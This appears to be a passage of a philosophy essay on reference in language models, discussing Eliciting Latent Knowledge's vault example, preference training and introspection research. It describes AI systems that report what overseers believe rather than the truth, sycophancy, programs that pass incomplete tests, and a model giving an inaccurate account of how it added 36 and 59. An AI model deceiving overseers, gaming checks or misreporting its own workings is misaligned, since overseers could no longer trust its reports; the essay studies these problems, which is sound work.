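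A more serious problem is that different things can have the same profile. As with the two identical models that print "Peano", another model could have the same features and connections as Claude 3 Sonnet but have inherited them from people talking about a different bridge. Their shared profile can't explain why the two models' states are about different bridges.

Rhee can reply that he is only explaining how a model uses the connection that history provides, not rejecting the causal account of reference. That is reasonable, but it means that reference doesn't consist in the profile alone, since the history explains which bridge the name is for. The profile helps to explain what the model can do with the name.

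We also need the history to explain mistakes. Rhee suggests that a model that gives a false answer has often activated the wrong profile, as when it confuses the two cities called Paris. Sometimes, though, the profile itself is wrong. If most people wrote that the Golden Gate Bridge was painted gold, gold paint would become part of the model's profile, and only the history would make this a mistake about the orange bridge in San Francisco.

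## A hidden diamond and answers trained on human judgement

If most people wrote that the Golden Gate Bridge was gold, a model trained on their text would probably repeat it. The model's makers could try to fix this by asking people to compare its answers and training it to give the kind of answer they prefer. This would work if those people knew that the bridge is orange, but if they also thought it was gold, the training would reinforce the mistake.

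Coelho Mollo and Millière's main argument for reference in language models works only if training on human judgement keeps states because they track the facts. The example of the bridge's colour suggests that it may instead keep them because they track what the judges believe.

### Training on the answers people prefer

Developers usually train a language model on examples of good responses to instructions before they ask people to compare its answers. One way to use the comparisons is to train a separate model to predict people's ratings and reward the language model for answers that get a high predicted rating. Another method, direct preference optimisation, skips the separate model. For a preferred answer A and a rejected answer B, it reduces

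loss = −ln σ(β[r(A) − r(B)]),

where r(A) is the logarithm of the factor by which A's probability has changed since this training began, and r(B) is the same for B. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β sets how closely the model has to stay to its earlier behaviour. At the start r(A) and r(B) are both zero, so the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. If β is 1 and training doubles the probability of A and halves that of B, the loss falls to about 0.22.

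Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine judges who rank answers solely by which contains more truth and fewer falsehoods. If training on these rankings gives the model's states the function of tracking facts, those states keep it even when the model makes mistakes, just as a failing heart still has the function of pumping blood. Coelho Mollo and Millière limit this claim to subjects on which the judges rewarded accuracy. They also think rewards for being helpful or harmless depend on the world, since advice about a dripping tap helps only if it stops the drip.

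But the formula contains only the judge's choice and has no term for whether A is true. A judge who wants the truer answer can only choose the one that seems truer.

### The vault and its two reporters

Christiano, Cotra and Xu wrote *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021) at the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety organisation. It describes a case in which something can seem true without being true. An AI system guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. Part of the system, the predictor, takes in images from the vault's camera and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera would show afterwards. People judge how good the predicted videos look. The system learns to predict their judgements and searches for actions that lead to good-looking videos.

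Many of these plans are too complicated for a person to follow. One plan might keep a robber out, while another might let him put a photograph of the diamond in front of the camera and leave with the real one. The videos of the two outcomes could look identical, so people would rate the plans equally.

However, to predict that the camera will keep showing a diamond after the robber tampers with it, the predictor has to take the tampering into account. Christiano and colleagues therefore consider adding a reporter, a part of the network that uses the predictor's internal states to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They would train it on easy cases, in which a weaker AI runs the vault and people can tell what happened from the video and the actions. They describe two reporters that this training could produce.

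The direct translator converts the predictor's states into human terms. For example, the predictor might represent what is at every point (x, y, z), while a person thinks of the diamond as being in the vault, in a robber's bag or out of the country. The direct translator would find the diamond's coordinates and determine which description applies.

The human simulator works out what a person who saw the predicted video and the actions would believe, and ignores what the predictor's states imply about the diamond. In the easy cases people are right, so the two reporters give the same answers and have the same loss. If a photograph hides a theft, the direct translator answers "no" and the human simulator answers "yes".

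Christiano and colleagues look for training methods that work even in the worst case, so they reject any method that could plausibly fail. They don't claim that a network would learn the human simulator, so the vault example isn't evidence about existing models. But it does show that good answers in training can't establish that a system reports the facts.

It is also a hard case for selected functions. If the judges never made a mistake in training, "tracks the diamond" and "tracks what people believe about the diamond" explain the reporter's rewards equally well. Coelho Mollo and Millière think philosophers worry too much about whether content is determinate, because a theory of content is meant to explain how systems behave. But the diamond's owner needs to know which of the two contents the reporter's state has, because only a reporter that tracks the diamond would alert her to a theft.

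The predictor's states could also be less informative than the story suggests. Once a photograph covers the lens, the real diamond's location no longer affects the video, so the predictor has to represent the photograph but needn't represent where the robber went. The networks trained on Othello were similarly poor at distinguishing positions that allowed the same moves. A direct translator might then be able to report the tampering but not whether the diamond had left the country.

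### When the judges are wrong 50 times

Suppose judges mark 1,000 yes-or-no answers and give a point for each one they think is right. They are right about 950 of the questions. A state that tracks the truth earns 950 points, while a state that tracks what the judges believe earns all 1,000. As Christiano and colleagues note, any human mistake in the training answers favours the human simulator.

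Better judges would reduce this advantage but not reverse it. If the judges were right 990 times, the truthful state would lose only 10 points, and if they were always right, the two states would tie.

The calculation assumes that the judges' marks follow their beliefs. Suppose that 40 of the 50 mistakes come from a common misconception, and that in the other 10 the judges knew the answer but pressed the wrong button. The state that tracks belief then earns 990 points, and the state that tracks truth still earns 950. If all 50 mistakes were slips, both states would earn 950. So training favours belief over truth only to the extent that the judges have false beliefs a network can predict. This is likely to be a problem when a misconception is popular or a theft is skilfully hidden.

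A network also has to be able to compute what the judges believe. If that takes much more computation than finding the true answer, training might produce a network that gives true answers and loses the 50 points. Christiano and colleagues discuss ways to push training towards the direct translator when both reporters fit the data, but argue that these methods aren't sufficient.

A network could also earn full reward by working out the true answer, then changing it on subjects where people are usually wrong. Since most of what people believe is true, a state that tracked the facts would help to earn most of the reward, and training would tend to preserve it. This supports Coelho Mollo and Millière's argument, which requires only that some states have the function of tracking facts. But the vault's owner could still get an answthat differs from what those states imply.

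They could also reply that the facts explain why the judges' beliefs earned so much reward. The judges were right 950 times because they had read about the subject or checked it. A full explanation of why training kept the state would then include the facts, even though they affected the rewards only through the judges. That seems right for the 950, but the judges' beliefs also explain the other 50 rewards, so it matters how the judges formed their beliefs.

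Reynolds (2026), in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, points out that approval is something in the world that a model can track. Judges may like confident answers, or answers that agree with them. A model trained on their ratings can learn very accurately what they like while its statements become less accurate. Reynolds treats sycophancy as the clearest case. He predicts that training on ratings will improve accuracy mainly where the judges have evidence about the subject, for instance from looking it up.

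Reynolds also uses this point to sort out a disagreement about what training on human judgement does. Grindrod thinks it is too marginal to determine whether a model has content. Ruyant thinks it helps fix what a model represents, which he takes to be a class of appropriate things to write rather than the world. Reynolds argues that both could be right about what they set out to explain, but that neither view settles whether the training corrects a model towards the facts.

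### Rewards from proofs, tests and measurements

Developers can sometimes replace the judges with an automatic check, such as a proof checker, which accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed rules. An invalid proof gets no reward even if mathematicians would find it convincing, so a state that tracked validity would help the system get more reward than one that tracked what mathematicians find convincing.

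Tests for computer programs are less strict. Suppose a model writes programs for 1,000 tasks, and the tests for 50 of them are incomplete, so they also accept a simpler program that fails on untested inputs. Working programs still earn the full reward every time, unlike truthful answers graded by mistaken judges. But a model that writes the simpler program on those 50 tasks also earns the full reward, and training may produce that program first. If some tests also rejected working programs, a model that wrote them would lose reward.

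A measurement has the same weakness as a human judge. If a thermometer reads two degrees too high in direct sunlight, a network rewarded for matching its readings will do best by predicting the wrong temperature on sunny days. The vault's camera is also a measuring instrument, and the robber's photograph exploits the difference between what the camera records and what is in the room. A scale under the pedestal would reveal the swap if the robber left a photograph, but not if he left a glass copy of the same weight. Christiano and colleagues think extra sensors are a good idea but don't want to rely on them, because a powerful enough system might find a plan that defeats every sensor.

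Automatic checks are still an improvement, because flattery doesn't affect a proof checker or a thermometer. Reynolds concludes that what a model's rewards measured matters more than how much of this later training it has had. But the rewards don't settle every question about reference. If a mathematician mistranslates a conjecture into the checker's language, the checker can correctly accept a proof of a different statement.

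### Getting the truthful answer out

A test of whether a reporter tracks the facts or the judges' beliefs has to use questions where the two differ. Random questions are an inefficient way to find these. If the judges are wrong about 5 percent of questions, the chance that a random set of 20 contains none of their mistakes is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 percent, and in that case a perfect human simulator would get all 20 right.

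It would be better to choose questions on which the judges are wrong, but to do that the experimenter has to know more than they do. She could stage thefts that the video doesn't show and check whether the reporter mentions them. If it didn't, she could add those cases to the training set, but the reporter might then learn to simulate a better-informed person. Christiano and colleagues consider several ways of enriching the training data and argue that none solves the problem.

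The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a proposal to reward reporters that respond to differences the camera doesn't show, which can be done without knowing the right answers. For example, the video can look the same whether the diamond is safe or somebody has hacked the camera and stolen it. The human simulator has to give the same answer in both situations, since a person would see the same video, while the direct translator can give different answers.

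This would count against a pure human simulator, but a reporter could also earn the reward by responding to the wrong difference. Suppose the predictor represents rain outside the vault, where the camera can't see it. A reporter that changed its answer about the diamond whenever it rained would be responding to a real difference in the world, but its answers wouldn't help the owner learn whether the diamond was still there.

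Another approach is to look at how the predictor arrives at its prediction. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* aims to separate predictions that the diamond will stay in the vault from predictions that it will only appear to. Normally the predictor expects the camera to show a diamond because there is one on the pedestal. When it expects the same picture because of a photograph, the computation behind the prediction should be unusual, and a monitor could raise an alarm without translating the predictor's states into human terms. But a new lamp in the vault might also make the computation unusual, so the owner would still have to find out what caused the alarm.

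Researchers could also train a probe to read the truth from the predictor's states. Like the truth probes that failed on negated statements, this one might learn a proxy instead, perhaps what people would believe.

### What the owner's "diamond" points to

*ARC's first technical report*, from the Alignment Research Center, summarises the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. That raises the question of what makes a mapping correct.

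In *The Pointers Problem*, John Wentworth represents a person as an agent with a model of the world, made up of variables X, and a function u(X) that measures how good things are by her own values. She chooses the actions that maximize the expected value E[u(X)]. She infers most of these variables, such as trees, cars and other people's happiness, from what she sees and hears.

Suppose u is 1 if the vault owner's diamond is in the vault and 0 if it isn't. She watches the video and becomes 99 percent sure that the diamond is there, so E[u] is 0.99. But if a robber has taken it, u is 0 even if her estimate is high. She wants the diamond itself to be there. An AI that aimed to raise her estimate could succeed by changing what the video shows. To aim at u, the AI has to know what "the diamond" in her model refers to in the world.

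The variable seems to her to be the diamond itself, which is why Wentworth calls such variables pointers. He asks which features of the world, or of another model, correspond to the variables in a person's model, and what makes them correspond.

Learning from a person's choices won't solve the problem. Wentworth imagines an AI that shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks her to rank them. She ranks a world low if she notices mass graves in its news photographs, but misses genocides that the pictures don't show. The AI may conclude that she prefers genocides to stay out of the news. The AI also can't learn from her choices how much she values the happiness of people those choices will never affect, though she may value it a great deal.

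Some variables in a person's model of the world may not correspond to anything. A person who cares about the happiness of ghosts wants the ghosts to be happy, and doesn't just want to think they are. An AI that adopted her model would be wrong about the world, while one that used a better model would have no variable for ghosts. Wentworth is more optimistic about trees because they share a pattern that helps predict what an unfamiliar tree will be like. Even a system with a very different model could find that pattern useful.

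Many cases are less clear than ghosts or trees. *The Pointer Resolution Problem* imagines an 18th-century altruist who is deciding whether to eat meat and asks whether animals have souls. A helpful person could explain that souls aren't what he really cares about, or answer the question he seems to have in mind. A commenter objects that the modern idea of moral status may be just as confused as the idea of a soul. Even if the helper's model is better than the altruist's, it may still be wrong.

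Abram Demski, from whose posts Wentworth took the problem's name, proposes in *Teleosemantics & Swampman* that the meaning of something is what it has been optimised to reflect. This resembles the selected-function account that Coelho Mollo and Millière use. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* explains that philosophers usually take the relevant functions from biology, such as the pineal gland's function of secreting melatonin. Demski puts less weight on biology, so in his account learning or a community's corrections can also give something a meaning.

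This explains why the owner's variable in the vault example is about the diamond. Jewellers test stones, buyers complain about fakes, and people correct each other's use of the word "diamond". These practices adjust the concept so that it matches diamonds and not just things that look like them. If the vault contains only a photograph of the diamond, her belief that the diamond is there is therefore wrong, even if nobody ever finds out. This gives a standard for judging whether a translation is correct, but not a method for finding a correct one.

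It doesn't give a clear answer for ghosts, since nothing could have adjusted a concept to match them. In a comment on Wentworth's essay, Demski argues that nobody should impose a solution from outside. People have often found out that something they valued wasn't real, and Demski thinks an AI should learn how they would want to handle such discoveries. Demski also warns against simply replacing a person's beliefs with an AI's. If the AI believed that the moon was made of blue cheese, its plans could be bad even if it had the person's values exactly right. Demski's approach seems sensible, but it makes the correct translation depend partly on what people would accept after reflection, which is also hard to learn from their behaviour.

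Demski's account also helps explain how the reporter's answer can be false. Someone who lies that the sun is green today hasn't chosen his words to match the sun, but Demski thinks they still mean that the sun is green, because the wider community works to keep words meaningful. In the same way, when a human simulator answers that the diamond is on the pedestal, the sentence can be about the diamond and still be false. The words would get their reference from public language, even if the only function of the state that produced them was to match people's beliefs.

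Demski leaves open whether "optimised" has to describe a thing's history. On the historical reading, some process must actually have shaped the thing. On the structural reading, it is enough that we can predict the thing well by assuming it is optimised for a purpose. The structural reading oddly implies that gas particles that happened to spell "1+1=2" would mean something, but it fits cases in which the history doesn't seem to matter. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine a model that learned only to predict text, but by coincidence has the same weights as one that people also trained for accuracy. On their view, whether the first model's states refer depends on whether prediction alone can give states the right functions. On the structural reading, both models' states would have the same contents.

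The structural reading may be more useful to the vault's owner. If the judges were always right in training, the reporter's training history fits the diamond and people's beliefs about it equally well. A staged theft could still show whether the diamond or those beliefs better predict the reporter's answers.

### Finding an error that training never saw

Even if the reporter is a direct translator and its state refers to the diamond, its answer may be wrong, because the predictor can make mistakes about the room. Reynolds argues that having a referent doesn't guarantee a way to discover and correct such a mistake. He accepts, for the sake of argument, that language models' states can refer, and asks what is needed to correct new errors.

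He asks this about a whole arrangement, meaning a model together with whatever tools, records, sensors and people can affect its answer at the time. The arrangement has what he calls corrective control if it can detect and repair a new error. This takes five things. If a guard checks the vault, they are:

1. She can get into the vault and see the pedestal, so the diamond's real situation affects what she observes.
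2. She has some means of telling a diamond from glass.
3. She doesn't rely on the camera, which would repeat the mistake.
4. Her report is specific enough to show which answer is wrong.
5. Somebody corrects the answer in time.

If any of these is missing, the check fails. Reynolds gives the example of a thermometer with a separate monitor that correctly alerts people when the readings drift. If people ignore every alert, the arrangement can detect errors but can't correct them.

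A model with no such checks still benefits from corrections that people made before it was trained. Scientists threw out bad measurements, editors fixed mistakes, and the surviving text shaped the model's weights. Reynolds calls this derivative answerability. It depends on what people were correcting for, since propagandists also revise their texts, but to make them more persuasive, and a model trained on those texts inherits those revisions. Rewards from a proof checker or a program's tests can strengthen this inheritance, but they stop when training does. A model that learned arithmetic from a checker still cannot check whether today's sales figure is right.

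Two identical sentences can therefore differ in how open they are to correction. "The sample contains 3.2 mg of lead" might come from a laboratory instrument that technicians regularly calibrate, or from a model that prints it because such numbers are common in laboratory reports. The sentence is true under the same conditions in both cases, but a change in the sample would change only the instrument's number.

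The same applies to Williams's example in which Poland moves its capital to Kraków. A model that finished training before the move may have a state about Poland, but the move can't affect its answer. If the model can search the news, a report of the move can reach it, unless the search returns an old page.

Reynolds expects models without such access to be better at general patterns than at particular records. They should often get a well-documented subject right and still invent quotations, authors or reference numbers. Search should help with those errors, but not with questions that need a new measurement. To test this, he proposes asking models some medical questions that guidelines can answer and others that depend on a patient's current condition. Search should mainly improve answers about the guidelines, and a measuring tool should mainly improve answers about the patient. It would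 count against his account if search alone helped equally with both. So far he has tried his analysis only on simulated data, which can't show that real systems behave this way.

He also proposes comparing checkers that are equally accurate overall but differ in how often they repeat the model's mistakes. Suppose a model gets 100 of 1,000 yes-or-no questions wrong, and two checkers each get 100 wrong as well. The first checker, from the same family of models, repeats 80 of the model's mistakes, so it catches 20 and wrongly challenges 20 correct answers. The second, trained separately, repeats only 10, so it catches 90 and wrongly challenges 90 correct answers. If a person who can find the truth reviews every challenged answer, she will remove 90 mistakes with the second checker instead of 20 with the first, but she will have to review 180 answers instead of 40.

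A second network trained on the vault's videos might be very accurate overall but add almost nothing, because the photograph that fooled the first network would probably fool it too.

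## A model that adds one way and describes another

Before training a second network to check the first, the vault's owner could ask the first one how it reached its answer. The explanation would help her only if it described what the network had done. Researchers at Anthropic compared a model's explanation with its actual computation on a much easier question, the sum of 36 and 59, and the explanation was wrong.

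### Two routes to 95

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model Anthropic released in October 2024. They built a substitute for part of the model, with 30 million features in place of its neurons, and traced which features strengthened or weakened others in producing an answer. To see what the addition features responded to, they tested them on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99.

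When the model adds 36 and 59, it estimates the size of the answer by one route and works out the last digit by another. On the first route, a feature for adding something near 57 leads to one for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which leads to one for sums near 92. On the second, a feature for numbers ending in 9 leads, through an intermediate step, to one for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9, which leads to one for sums ending in 5. The model has memorised what 6 and 9 make, as many people have.

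Neither route involves carrying a 1, and neither gives the answer alone. Together they give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92. The estimate can be rough, since anything from 91 to 99 is closer to 95 than to 85 or 105.

The researchers then asked the model how it had got 95. It answered that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens to get 9. They traced how it produced 95 in this conversation too, and found the same features as before. The model had described a good way to add 36 and 59, but not the one it had used. Lindsey and colleagues think this is because the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, while its own method came from adjustments to its weights that improved its answers.

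The model also uses the feature for 6 and 9 in text that contains no written sum. For example, the feature was active just before the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Volume 1 came out in 1960, so a volume's year is 1959 plus its number, or 1995 for volume 36. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for 9 and 9, the model's prediction changed to 1998.

Other models may add differently. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that three mid-sized models represent numbers along a helix and proposed that the models add by manipulating this helix. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) found that a wide range of models have separate groups of neurons for separate digits of the answer. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) traced wrong digits to mistakes in an internal state for the carry, so "I carried the 1" might be partly true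 of a model with such a state.

A model's description of how it adds may also be true when the model writes out its working. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) examined 202 written solutions to sums of four- and six-digit numbers and found 195 steps that explicitly added a carry from an earlier column. The model can use these written steps, and a reader can check them. Haiku wrote no such steps for 36 + 59 and gave its answer in one word.

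### Changing a state and asking about it

Lindsey and colleagues had to infer what Haiku was doing before they could say that its explanation was wrong. In other experiments, researchers put a state into a model and ask the model about it, so they already know the right answer.

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey tested whether a model could notice a concept, such as bread, added to its activations. He recorded the model's activations just before it answered "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for other words. He then told the model that he might inject a thought, added the resulting pattern to its activations, and asked whether it noticed one. At the best layer and injection strength, Claude Opus 4.1 noticed the injection and named the concept about 20 percent of the time. With nothing injected, the released Claude models never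 claimed to notice a thought in 100 trials. In the successful trials, the model mentioned an injected thought before it had written anything about the concept, so it couldn't have inferred the injection from its own words.

Lindsey also put a random word, such as "bread", into the model's side of a conversation and asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model usually called the word an accident. If he injected the pattern for "bread" into its activations from before the word appeared, the model was more likely to accept the word as its own and give a reason for saying it. Its answer depended on an earlier internal state, but the reason was made up, like the explanation about carrying the 1.

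Models detect a change more easily than they identify it. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, injected 821 concepts into two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Qwen reported an injection in 53.9 percent of coherent answers at its best layer for detection, but it named the right concept in no more than 13.9 percent at any layer. Of the wrong concepts it named, 74.8 percent were "apple." Lederman and Mahowald compare this to Nisbett and Wilson's account of human introspection, in which people notice that something unusual has happened in their minds and then make up what it was.

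Injections also made Qwen more willing to agree with false statements. At one setting, it said 29 percent of the time that it detected a feeling of having hands. It reported injected thoughts more often than that, so Lederman and Mahowald think it was detecting something. But at many other layers, it was just as likely to report an injection in a different model as in itself.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, suspected that models were only detecting that something was odd. They added trials without an injection, in which the prompt instead told the model that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B often reported an injected thought in these trials too. Even when the models were given the option to attribute the oddity to the prompt, they couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of trial apart.

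Singh and colleagues also imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations are unusually large. The rule might detect injections well, but they don't think it would be monitoring its own states. Their reason is that one state can vary with another without being about it, just as a state can carry information about bridges without being about bridges.

Other experiments have found that models have almost no ability to report changes made to them. Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, took more than 78,000 measurements from eight open models with up to 15 billion parameters. The models' answers separated altered runs from unaltered ones with an AUC of about 0.5007, where 0.5 is chance. Yet probes on the activations of two of these models detected the changes with 95.8 and 75 percent accuracy. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) found a similar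 gap with an injected "pain" state. The state changed a model's behaviour, and researchers could train the model to name it perfectly. But when they only asked about it, the model reported it no more often than in matched control trials, apart from one excess of 2.2 percentage points.

Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, followed this gap through training. They altered OLMo 3 32B's activations for one of nine sentences and asked the model which sentence they had picked. After the model had trained on 8.4 billion tokens, a probe identified the sentence 98.3 percent of the time, while the model was right 11.1 percent of the time, which is chance. When the model finished its training on text, the probe was right 99.1 percent of the time and the model 89.6 percent.

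However, this task may not require much introspection. The same kind of probe was right 37.2 percent of the time on an untrained network, so the location of the change is fairly easy to read from the activations. The trained model's score also fell to 37.7 percent when the researchers made the change at a different layer.

How often a model detects injected concepts depends heavily on its training and the prompt. Macar and colleagues (2026) found in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* that Gemma3-27B detected 10.8 percent of injections with no false alarms. When they removed an activation pattern involved in refusing requests, it detected 63.8 percent, with false alarms in 7.3 percent of control trials. They also found that a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model began to distinguish injections from control trials only after training on preferred and rejected answers. In *Latent Introspection*,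 adding accurate information about AI introspection to the prompt raised a model's detection rate from 0.3 to 39.9 percent, with only 0.6 percent more false alarms. Training a model on the task itself can work better still. *Training Introspective Behavior* (2025) reports 85 percent accuracy with no false alarms, and the trained model could also detect concepts it hadn't been trained on.

Even a model that detected every injection might not be able to explain how it adds. An injected pattern for "bread" is out of place, whereas the two routes to 95 are part of how Haiku normally works. Researchers could test its explanations more directly by replacing the feature for 6 and 9 with the one for 9 and 9 while it adds 36 and 59. If this worked as it did with the journal, the model would answer 98. They could then change the printed answer back to 95, so that the model couldn't work backwards from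 98, and ask how it had added the ones digits. If its explanation gave 6 plus 9 as 15, it would probably be based on the question. An answer of 18 would be evidence that the explanation depended on the altered state.

### Three ways to lack a grasp

Haiku's theory of addition includes generalisations such as "6 and 9 make a number ending in 5". A system could fail to grasp such a theory because it can't state it, because it can't recognise evidence against it, or because it can't revise it.

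Haiku failed to state how it adds when it answered in one step. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) tested 21 open models on another kind of learned theory, their knowledge of grammar. It compared the models' answers about language with the probabilities they gave to pieces of text, and found that the answers weren't a good guide to what the models had learned.

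But models can sometimes state regularities in their own behaviour. The same study mentions models that other researchers had trained to write insecure code, which could then describe their code as insecure. In *Looking Inward* (Binder and colleagues, 2024), models trained to predict their own behaviour predicted it better than other models trained on the same information. They did poorly when the behaviour involved a long output, such as a story. A model may also be able to predict what it will do without being able to describe how it does it.

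Suppose Haiku had wrongly learned that 6 and 9 make a number ending in 4, so it answered 94. If it then wrote out the columns and got 95, it could recognise that 94 was wrong. To recognise that its *rule* was wrong, it would also have to notice that it made the same mistake with 16 + 29 and 76 + 19. It could do this by looking through a list of its past answers. A system that can't state its theory might therefore still be able to recognise evidence against it.

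The experiments with injected concepts don't test this ability, because they test whether a model notices an unusual state, and a mistaken rule wouldn't be unusual for a model that used it every time. A model could be excellent at detecting injections and still never notice that it had been adding 6 and 9 wrongly since training.

If a user pointed out the mistake, Haiku could write out its sums for the rest of the chat, but the mistaken rule would still be in its weights in the next chat. A product that saves notes between chats might include an instruction to write out such sums, which would improve the model's answers without correcting the rule. Correcting it would take more training or a direct change to the weights.

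The arthritis patient could do all three once his doctor had corrected him. A frog presumably can't state anything about size and distance, but if Burge is right, it still perceives the fly.

### A fact about the concept or a norm for the thinker

If Haiku's state for sums ending in 5 refers to what its label suggests, it is correct for 36 + 59 and incorrect for 36 + 58. We could think of this constraint as part of what makes the state the concept it is. A state that was correct for different sums would then be a different concept, whatever the system knew about it. Or we could think of the constraint as a norm, a standard that a thinker is supposed to meet, which seems to require a thinker that can recognise when it has failed to.

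Photographs help show why it might be a fact. A photograph of one twin isn't a photograph of the other, even if they look exactly alike, because the light came from only one of them. People looking at it may be unable to tell which twin it shows. In much the same way, Burge's patient and his double have different concepts, though neither man could tell from the inside which one he has.

This reading gives a plausible result for the addition example. Most sums that people write down are correct, so a model predicts text better if it tracks how sums end, which is presumably why training kept the state. If so, the state is wrong whenever it is active for 36 + 58, even if the model could never detect the error. The false explanation about carrying doesn't affect this, because it is a mistake about how the model adds, not about the sum of 36 and 59.

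It is less clear whether the state is about numbers or about the digits we write them in. Whether a number ends in 5 depends on the notation, but 95 leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 10 however we write it. The journal example shows that the state doesn't depend on a plus sign, but that example still uses ordinary digits. Researchers could check whether the feature is also active for XXXVI + LIX, which is 36 + 59 written without a 6 or a 9. If it isn't, the state may be only about digits. Either way, researchers would settle the question by looking at the state and its history, without asking what the model understands.

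Someone who thinks that reference involves a norm could object that this makes it too easy for something to count as a mistake. A boulder that rolls past a speed-limit sign at 80 miles an hour exceeds the limit but doesn't break the law. On Greenberg's responsibility view, the limit applies even to a driver who missed the sign, and she can still understand what she did wrong when a police officer stops her. Perhaps a state that is active for the wrong sum is more like the boulder than the driver.

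Rattan's principle of transparency, which rules out conflicting attitudes to the same thought, supports this objection. Suppose researchers swap the features so that Haiku answers 98, and it then explains that the ones make 15 and the tens make 9. The explanation implies the answer is 95. A person who noticed the conflict would have to give up one of the answers. If the model can't detect the conflict, it is hard to see how the principle could guide what it does.

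On this reading, Haiku's one-word answer wouldn't be enough to show that it has a concept of the sum. A model would come closer to showing this if it checked its quick answers by writing out the columns, corrected the wrong ones, and kept the right ones even when a user objected.

Making this a requirement for reference is a problem because a system can recognise a mistake about something only if it was already referring to it. If Haiku discovers that it was wrong about 36 + 59, its earlier state must have been about 36 + 59. Otherwise it has only replaced one state with another. Rattan rejects a similar argument against giving reflection a role in human concepts, but he mainly discusses philosophical concepts that people only partly understand, such as validity. He could be right about those even if a state that tracks the last digits of sums needs no reflection.

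So it seems best to treat the constraint as a fact when we ask what a state refers to. The norm matters when we ask whether the system has made a mistake that we could hold against it. If Haiku's rule for 6 and 9 were wrong, its state would be wrong about the sum from the beginning. But we could reasonably say Haiku should have known better only if it could have recognised the mistake and done something about it.

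### What other people can supply

The people who train, correct and interpret a model could perhaps supply the grasp it lacks, but in the addition example they can't have done so in time to explain why the state refers. People who wrote the training text knew how to add, and their correct sums gave the model something to match. But presumably nobody knew how Haiku added until researchers traced the two routes. If its states were already about sums, that didn't depend on anyone's grasp of the model's own theory, much as Newton could think about limits before anyone could say exactly what a limit was.

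People can still do things with the theory that the model can't. Lindsey and colleagues could state it after tracing it. If the rule for 6 and 9 had been wrong, they could have recognised the pattern in the model's mistakes, and its developers could have retrained the model. Similarly, Ferrara's probe can detect a change that the model doesn't report. This is a bit like a blood test, which lets a laboratory measure the cholesterol in a patient's blood even though she can't feel it.

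Training can move some of these abilities into the model. Ferrara reports that a model trained to report changes correctly identified all 100 altered runs and all 100 unaltered ones, even though the changes were in directions it hadn't encountered in training. It did this without a probe or a person reading its activations, so the ability was in the model itself. However, the model might have learned to detect a side effect of the change. *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) cites evidence that trained reports may rely on signals that only accompany the state in question.

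A rough test of what belongs to a model is to imagine removing the people and their instruments. Haiku would still have its two routes for adding, and its states would still be right or wrong about sums. What those states refer to may depend on the history of the training text, which lies outside the model, but that history has already happened. A photograph of one twin is still a photograph of her after everyone who knew her has died. However, without the researchers there would be no correct statement of how Haiku adds, and without its developers nobody would correct a bad rule in its weights. The abilities to describe its method correctly and to fix its rules therefore belong to the model, the people and their instruments together.

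This also limits how far other people can help a model answer to a norm. If an accountant notices that her calculator has given a wrong figure, she, not the calculator, is responsible for correcting it. We could treat the two as a single system that recognises its errors, but only because she is part of it. If Haiku depends on its developers in the same way, the norm applies to Haiku and its developers together.

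Even researchers with tools for tracing a model's computation can have a poor grasp of how it reaches its answers. In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues said their tracing method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. For 36 + 59, anyone can check the answer, and the researchers could also say roughly how the model got it. For most of the other prompts, they might have been able to check the answer but not explain how the model produced it.
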